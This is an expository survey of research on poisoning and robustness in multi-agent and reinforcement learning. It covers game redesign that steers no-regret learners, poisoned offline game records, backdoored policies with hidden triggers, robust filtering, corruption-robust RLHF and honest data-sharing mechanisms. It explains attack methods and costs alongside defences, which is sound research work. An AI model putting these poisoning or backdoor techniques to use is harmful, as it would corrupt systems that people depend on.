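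*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) assumes that the players are no-regret learners. A player's regret is its total loss minus the loss it would have had from always playing the best single action in hindsight, given what the others played. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, for example as Tᵅ with α below 1, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Each player sees only its own loss.

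An outside designer can change the players' losses, but only changes at outcomes the players actually reach count against the designer. The designer leaves the losses at the target outcome unchanged and alters the others so that each player's target action is strictly dominant. As the players learn, they settle on the target outcome, where there are no changes to count.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player's loss is −1 for a win, 0 for a tie and +1 for a defeat. The designer wants both players to choose rock. If the margin is 1, the new losses are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

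| | Other player: rock | Other player: paper or scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1/2, +1/2 |
| Paper or scissors | +1/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If the other player chooses rock, a player's loss is 0 for rock and 1/2 for anything else. If the other player chooses paper or scissors, the loss is −1/2 for rock and 0 for anything else. Rock is better by 1/2 in both cases. The game also remains zero-sum, so the two players' losses always add up to zero.

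The guarantee follows from this gap. A player adds 1/2 to its regret each time it fails to choose rock, so with expected regret R it fails about 2R times, and two players are off target in at most 4R rounds. Ma and colleagues prove that with M players, the expected number of off-target rounds grows no faster than MTᵅ. For a fixed number of players, the designer's total cost also grows as Tᵅ, because it pays a limited amount in each of those rounds. For EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm, α is 1/2.

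This design works only when the designer can both raise and lower losses around the target. If the target is rock against paper, the first player already has the largest possible loss, so the designer cannot make any alternative worse. In that case, the designer starts with a game in which the target is dominant and gradually moves the target's losses towards their original values. This method works more slowly. In Wu's account of the experiments, the players chose the target in 88% of ten million rounds.

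The same method can help the players. In the volunteer's dilemma with three players, volunteers get nothing, and anyone who leaves the work to others gains 1. If nobody volunteers, each player loses 10. After the redesign, a player who holds back while the other two volunteer loses 2/3 instead of gaining 1, and each volunteer receives 1/3. All three players volunteered in 60% of rounds over 10,000 rounds, and in 98% over ten million. The average cost per round fell from 0.98 to 0.05 as the players settled on volunteering. A government could use taxes and subsidies to change payoffs like this, but it would have to know the original game.

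### Poisoning the record of past games

In Wu's later chapters, players learn from a stored record, and the attacker alters the recorded rewards before the players compute an equilibrium. In a Markov game, which has states as well as players, the attacker has to achieve the target in every state.

One attack makes the target actions strictly dominant. Since careful players allow for errors in their estimates, Wu requires the lowest plausible value of each target action to exceed the highest plausible value of any alternative. The smallest attack that achieves this can be found by solving a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently even with many variables.

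Attacking each player separately can cost more than attacking them as a group. In Wu's example, two players each choose action 1 or 2 and receive these rewards:

| | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player chooses 2 | 2 | 0 |

Action 1 is better by 1 in both columns, so an attacker who wants both players to choose it has nothing to change. An attacker who treats each player as a lone learner ignores the columns and sees only that action 1 earned 3 or 1 and action 2 earned 2 or 0. If the players usually chose different actions in the record, action 1 averages close to 1 and action 2 close to 2, so action 2 looks better and this attacker would make unnecessary changes.

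Making the target action dominant can still require large changes to the data, because the action has to be a player's best choice against every combination of the other players' actions. With ten players and two actions each, every player faces 512 combinations. For some datasets, the required change therefore grows exponentially with the number of players. The attack will also fail against some learners unless the dataset contains every combination of actions in every state.

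Installing a unique Nash equilibrium requires less than installing a dominant strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker only has to make each player worse off when that player alone leaves the target. If the target in rock-paper-scissors is (rock, rock), the attacker makes rock beat paper by a small margin. Wu's attack changed the rewards by a total of 2.02, and the outcome of paper against scissors did not matter. In matching pennies, a game with two actions each, the same method required about half as much change as installing a dominant strategy (99.47 against 198.38, with 100 records per outcome).

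In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random with set probabilities. An attacker may prefer one because a game that suddenly has a single obvious answer looks suspicious. Wu proved that a designer can make a mixed equilibrium unique only if both players mix over the same number of actions and the value of the game fits within the permitted rewards. All the actions a player uses must give the same expected reward, and the slightest error in the estimated rewards breaks that tie. The attack therefore works only if the players receive the exact payoffs rather than estimating them from noisy data.

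Wu gives a benign use here too. Two-finger Morra, an old guessing game, is slightly unfair. In a simplified version, the first player loses 1/12 per round on average. Raising one payoff from 2 to 2.04 and two others from −3 to −2.86 makes it fair without changing the players' best strategies.

### How far the assumptions reach

Of these attacks, the adaptive attack on Q-learning requires the most knowledge, since the attacker must know the environment and track the agent's Q-table as it changes. The bandit attacker needs to know the algorithm and the noise level but not the average rewards. Wu's dominance attack assumes nothing about the players' reasoning except that they will not choose a dominated action, but it has a higher attack cost and requires a complete record.

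Most of the guarantees for reinforcement learning and Markov games apply to small problems in which a table can list every state and action. There are far too many possible camera images to list this way. Ma and Zhang also tried their adaptive attack on a neural network learning to balance a pole, but their proofs do not extend to such learners.

Game redesign works against any no-regret algorithm, but the players must trust the losses they receive. Someone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors and sees the opponent's hand would not accept a loss for playing paper against rock. The method suits players who learn only from their own results, as automated bidders or recommendation systems might.

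In that setting, a better learner is easier to steer. Both the number of off-target rounds and the designer's cost grow as Tᵅ, so a lower α helps both the player and the attacker. Over a million rounds, Tᵅ is about 32,000 for α = 3/4 and 1,000 for α = 1/2. Work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 likewise found that multi-agent learning methods that converge faster are easier to poison. Low regret doesn't protect the player, because the player measures regret using losses that the attacker has already changed.

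Algorithms built for hostile conditions have the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), which Ma wrote with Zhijin Zhou after the doctorate, shows how to attack bandit algorithms that make no assumption about how rewards arise. These algorithms are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single arm on the rewards they see, but an attacker who changes those rewards can choose which arm that is. Other researchers have since studied attackers with more realistic powers. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the attacker adds fake data, as a user with false accounts could, and does not need to intercept genuine rewards.

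## Learning from corrupted data, and later work on preferences and data sharing

Halfway through the thesis, Zhang turns from planning attacks to designing learners that withstand them. Zhang models the problem as a game in which the learner first chooses an algorithm and a white-box attacker then chooses an attack to suit it. Because the environment and the attacker's aim are unknown to the learner, it has to choose the algorithm that performs best under the worst possible attack.

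*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, a 2018 paper by Zhang, Zhu and Stephen Wright, uses a few items with verified labels to find wrong labels in the rest of a training set. According to Zhang's *Research Directions* page, the paper found that even a small set of clean data helps against noisy data.

In Zhang's later work on reinforcement learning, the learner has no trusted items. An adversary may arbitrarily change a fraction ε of the data, and the learner does not know which data were changed. This is Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad.

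### A filter inside the learner

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to an agent that learns as it acts. The agent trains over many episodes, each a complete run of the task. The adversary sees everything that happens and, in up to a fraction ε of the episodes, can replace any reward with any number and any next state with another.

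No learner can recover from this completely. Zhang and colleagues construct two environments with different best policies and show that the adversary can make one look like the other. Because the learner cannot tell them apart, in at least one of them its policy falls short of the best by more than ε/(2(1 − γ)) with a probability of at least 1/4, where γ is the discount on future rewards. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall is more than 0.05, compared with a highest possible expected total of 10.

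The learner they study is natural policy gradient. In each round it runs a batch of episodes and records the total reward that followed each action. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this total from φ(s, a), a list of numbers describing the state and the action. If w is the list of fitted weights, the update is

new θ = θ + ηw

and the policy chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)). Actions with high predicted totals become more likely.

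The data affect the policy only through w, so the adversary has to spoil the regression to do any harm. If the false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a fraction ε of bad episodes adds an amount proportional to ε to the regression's mean squared error. The policy's loss grows with the square root of that error. With enough data it is therefore at most about

W √(|A| κ ε / (1 − γ)³)

where W limits the size of the weights, |A| is the number of actions, and κ is small if training starts from the kinds of state that the best policy visits. The ordinary algorithm achieves this without any added defence and without knowing ε.

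If the false rewards can be any size, the protection disappears. In the slides *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, 2024), the attacker multiplies all rewards by −100 in 1% of episodes. Suppose a good action earns 1 in each of 100 episodes and the attacker alters one of them. The total is then 99 − 100 = −1, so the action appears to have a negative average reward.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary regression with SEVER, a robust method developed by other researchers. SEVER first fits all the data and measures the strength and direction of each point's pull on the fit. It then finds the direction in which these pulls vary most and scores each point by how far its pull is from the average in that direction. If the scores are low overall, it stops. Otherwise, it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, discards the points that score above it, and fits again.

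With this filter, the regression's squared error is at most proportional to √ε, however large the false rewards are, so the policy's loss is at most proportional to ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32. Halving ε^(1/4) requires reducing ε to a sixteenth of its value. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better method could close the gap between ε^(1/4) and the unavoidable loss, which is proportional to ε.

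Both guarantees assume that training starts from well-chosen states. Zhang and colleagues also analysed a version that finds such states by exploring, but its guarantee is much weaker. The loss is proportional to d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features in φ, and choosing the learner's settings requires knowing ε.

### Running backwards

The researchers tested the filter on six simulated-robot tasks. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. The researchers tuned this factor to do the most damage to each learner. TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, did well without the attack but failed completely on all six tasks with it. The filtered version did as well under attack as TRPO did on clean data.

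In a demonstration with a factor of 100, TRPO was supposed to make a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run forwards. It learned to run backwards, while the filtered version ran forwards. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4 without the filter, which fits the theory about bounded corruption. Large changes do the most damage to an undefended learner, but the filter also caught more of the false data as the factor rose.

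The theory covers linear predictions and a small number of actions, whereas the tests used neural networks and continuous movements. The attack tested was simple, with a single adjustable number. An attack designed to evade the filter might succeed, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's attacks did on fixed datasets. SEVER also needs a great deal of memory and time when the network is large.

### A record that cannot be extended

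A learner with only a stored record is in a weaker position because it cannot collect more data. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary inspect the record and replace a fraction ε of its entries, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They proved that the worst-case loss is at least proportional to dHε, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

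The factor d arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes. In a problem small enough for a table, d is the number of state–action pairs. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 10,000 entries. At least one pair must have 100 entries or fewer, so an adversary with ε = 1% can change all the evidence about that pair. This holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner decided in advance how often to sample each pair. When d reaches 1/ε, no learner can be robust in the worst case. Estimating a single average is easier because good robust methods have an error that does not grow with the dimension.

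Zhang and colleagues' learner works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it uses robust regression to estimate an action's value from the reward and the value of the next state. If ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction in the feature space, the loss that remains with unlimited data is at most proportional to ε/ξ. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, this bound is at best proportional to dε, which matches the lower limit except for the dependence on H. When the data cover every direction, the learner does not need ε as an input.

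Real records are seldom so even. Hospital data, for example, contain few cases of treatments that doctors avoid. For such data, the learner subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, with larger penalties where data are scarcer. This pessimism stops it from choosing an action that looks good based on only a few entries. With enough data, it performs nearly as well as any policy that the record covers, with a remaining loss proportional to √ε. However, setting the penalty requires knowing ε or a close upper bound on it.

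For example, a record of choices between two actions might have 1,000 entries, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Action A appears 100 times and always earned 1. Action B appears 900 times and earned 1 half the time. If the data are clean, A is the better choice. But if A actually always earns 0, an adversary with ε = 10% could have produced the same record by changing all 100 of its rewards to 1.

A learner that does well on clean data has to choose A, and in the corrupted world it then loses 0.5 per choice. A pessimistic learner that allows for 10% corruption calculates that A could be worth as little as 0 and B no less than about 0.39, so it chooses B. If the data are clean, it loses 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that without full coverage, no method can do well both with and without corruption unless it knows which case it is in. An online learner can avoid this problem by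 trying A more often. A few trusted entries for A would also solve it.

A later paper, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023), goes beyond linear models, but its algorithm must still be given the total amount of corruption.

In 2024, Chen, Zhang, Zhu and Qiaomin Xie published a paper on offline RL with both corruption and heavy-tailed rewards, which take extreme values much more often than a bell curve would predict. Heavy tails make defence harder because a huge reward may be genuine. They aim to recover the best policy exactly. In general, this is possible only if the best action's value exceeds that of every other action by more than the adversary can shift the estimates.

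### Many sources, some of them hostile

A learner benefits from knowing where each piece of data came from. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), m sources send their experience to a central server. A fraction α of the sources are hostile and can report anything, and they may work together.

Chen and Zhang's group first solved a simpler problem, estimating one average from all the sources. The server draws an interval around each source's own average, wide enough to contain the true value almost certainly if the source is honest. It then finds the largest group of sources whose intervals all share a point, and averages their reports. With n measurements from each source and noise σ, the error is roughly

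(σ/√n) × (1/√m + α√(log m))

Both parts shrink as n grows. A hostile source has to stay close to the honest ones to remain in the group, and the honest sources' intervals get narrower with more data. If each source sends 10,000 measurements instead of 100, the intervals are a tenth as wide. But in a single pool of unlabelled data, the error from corruption does not disappear, however large the pool is.

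A source could also dominate the average by claiming to have an enormous amount of data, so the server cuts the largest 2αm batches down to the size of the next largest. This wastes data if an honest source has far more than the others, but the researchers proved that some such waste is unavoidable.

The server uses this estimator to calculate the value of each action. In the offline version, the loss from corruption falls towards zero as honest sources add data, provided that more than 2αm sources have tried each action that matters. The sources send only averages and counts, so they can keep their raw data private. The RL guarantees apply only to problems with finitely many states, and the server must know α. They also require the hostile share of sources to be below about a third, which an attacker could exceed by registering enough false sources.

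### Policies with a hidden trigger

Someone who cannot afford to train a policy may download one instead. A malicious supplier can plant a backdoor in it, so that the policy works normally until a trigger appears and then misbehaves. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving policy that crashes the car when a special sticker appears in its camera's view.

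In RL, the harm can be delayed. In one of their small examples, the correct action yields no immediate reward but leads to a total reward of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9. The triggered action yields a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. A user who watched only the immediate reward would think the policy had improved.

To apply the defence, the user first runs the policy somewhere safe, such as a closed test track where nobody can add a trigger, and records the states it visits. The user then finds the directions in which these states vary, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition. These directions make up the "safe subspace". Once the policy is in use, the user leaves it unchanged but projects every state onto this subspace before passing it to the policy, which removes any part of the state that lies outside the subspace.

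Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the state is a list of 32 bytes from the game's memory. One byte is always zero in normal play, and the attacker sets it to 255, which makes the player walk up to the opponent and get punched. In Breakout, a 6 × 6 pixel square near the top left of the screen makes the paddle freeze. With enough clean samples, the defence restored normal scores in both games. The tests used up to 24 samples for Boxing and up to 36,864 for Breakout, where each state has 28,224 numbers.

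The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, so an attacker who builds a trigger from patterns that occur in normal play would get past the projection. The user also has to choose the size of the subspace, and scores fell when it was too small or too large. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (Bentham's Gaze, 2024) notes that a safe-subspace defence needs extensive computing time to clean an agent.

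### Learning from comparisons

Zhang and Chen have since worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns to produce responses that people prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each response has a hidden reward r and that

probability that y beats y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

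*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of learning from such comparisons. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 9 and 10, and the learner compares each with a poor response whose reward is 0. The response with reward 9 loses about once in 8,100 comparisons and the one with reward 10 about once in 22,000, so the learner would need thousands of comparisons to detect any difference. If it compared the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73% of the time.

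The known bounds on how many comparisons earlier methods need grow exponentially with R, the range of the rewards. R is large when some answers are far better than others, as with questions that have one correct solution. Many methods make this worse by always taking one of the two responses from the original, weaker model. The improved model's response then wins nearly every comparison, so the model learns little.

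The new algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent supplies one of the two responses, and the policy learned in that stage becomes the next opponent. Training against even a weak opponent improves the reward by a constant amount, so after about R stages the opponent is good enough for close comparisons. Earlier methods explore by favouring responses that might have a high reward, while SE-POPO favours responses that might beat the current opponent, which a comparison can test directly.

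The number of comparisons now grows at most as R⁷. This answers a question other researchers had left open, but the power is high. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, while e^R is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ becomes smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21.

Tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used a reward model in place of human judges. SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO, the best earlier exploration method, and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which does not explore deliberately. The lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test with a different judge, where SE-POPO scored 40.1, XPO 38.2 and iterative DPO 36.1. SE-POPO's answers on that test were also about 4% longer than DPO's.

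The main proof assumes that preferences are linear in known features. The tested version left out part of the exploration bonus because computing that part required new responses from the model at every update, which was too slow. Chen and colleagues proved that the shorter bonus keeps essentially the same guarantee, but they suspect that the omission encouraged the longer answers.

SE-POPO assumes that the judges are honest, though inconsistent. In separate work on dishonest feedback, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) presents algorithms for a dataset in which an adversary has changed a fraction ε of the data. Their loss is proportional to √ε.

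Chen has also moved to diffusion models, which generate images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Chen's 2025 papers with Sun include work on controlling these models and using them to imitate an expert's behaviour.

### Making honest data the best choice

In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023), Chen, Zhu and Kirthevasan Kandasamy studied data contributors who may be selfish but are not hostile. In their setting, several parties want to estimate the same average and can share their measurements.

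In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories each want to minimize the variance of their final estimate plus their own spending. A single measurement has a variance of 100 and costs 0.01. A laboratory working alone would take 100 measurements, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. If all ten take 32 measurements each and pool them, each laboratory's total falls to about 0.63.

But a laboratory that takes no measurements and still receives the other 288 has a total of only 0.35. If every laboratory thinks this way, the ten together take about 100 measurements, no more than one would have taken alone. Requiring 32 from each would not solve the problem, because a laboratory could make up its measurements.

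The organizer can instead make what a laboratory receives depend on what it submits. The organizer compares each laboratory's data with everyone else's and returns noisier data when they disagree. A laboratory that has measured nothing does not know the average, so its invented numbers will probably be wrong and it will receive a poor dataset. The organizer can also pay laboratories more for data that agree with the rest. If the noise or payments are set correctly, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no laboratory gains by cheating if the others are honest.

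Chen lists two 2025 papers with Alex Clinton and others that continue this work. One is about parties that differ from one another, and covers fairness as well as individual rationality, the requirement that nobody does worse by taking part than by working alone. The other uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far apart the distributions of two samples are. A test based on this statistic can detect invented data that have the right average but the wrong spread.

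Rules like these depend on most of the data being reported honestly. If most laboratories agreed on false numbers, the organizer would penalize the one that had actually taken measurements.
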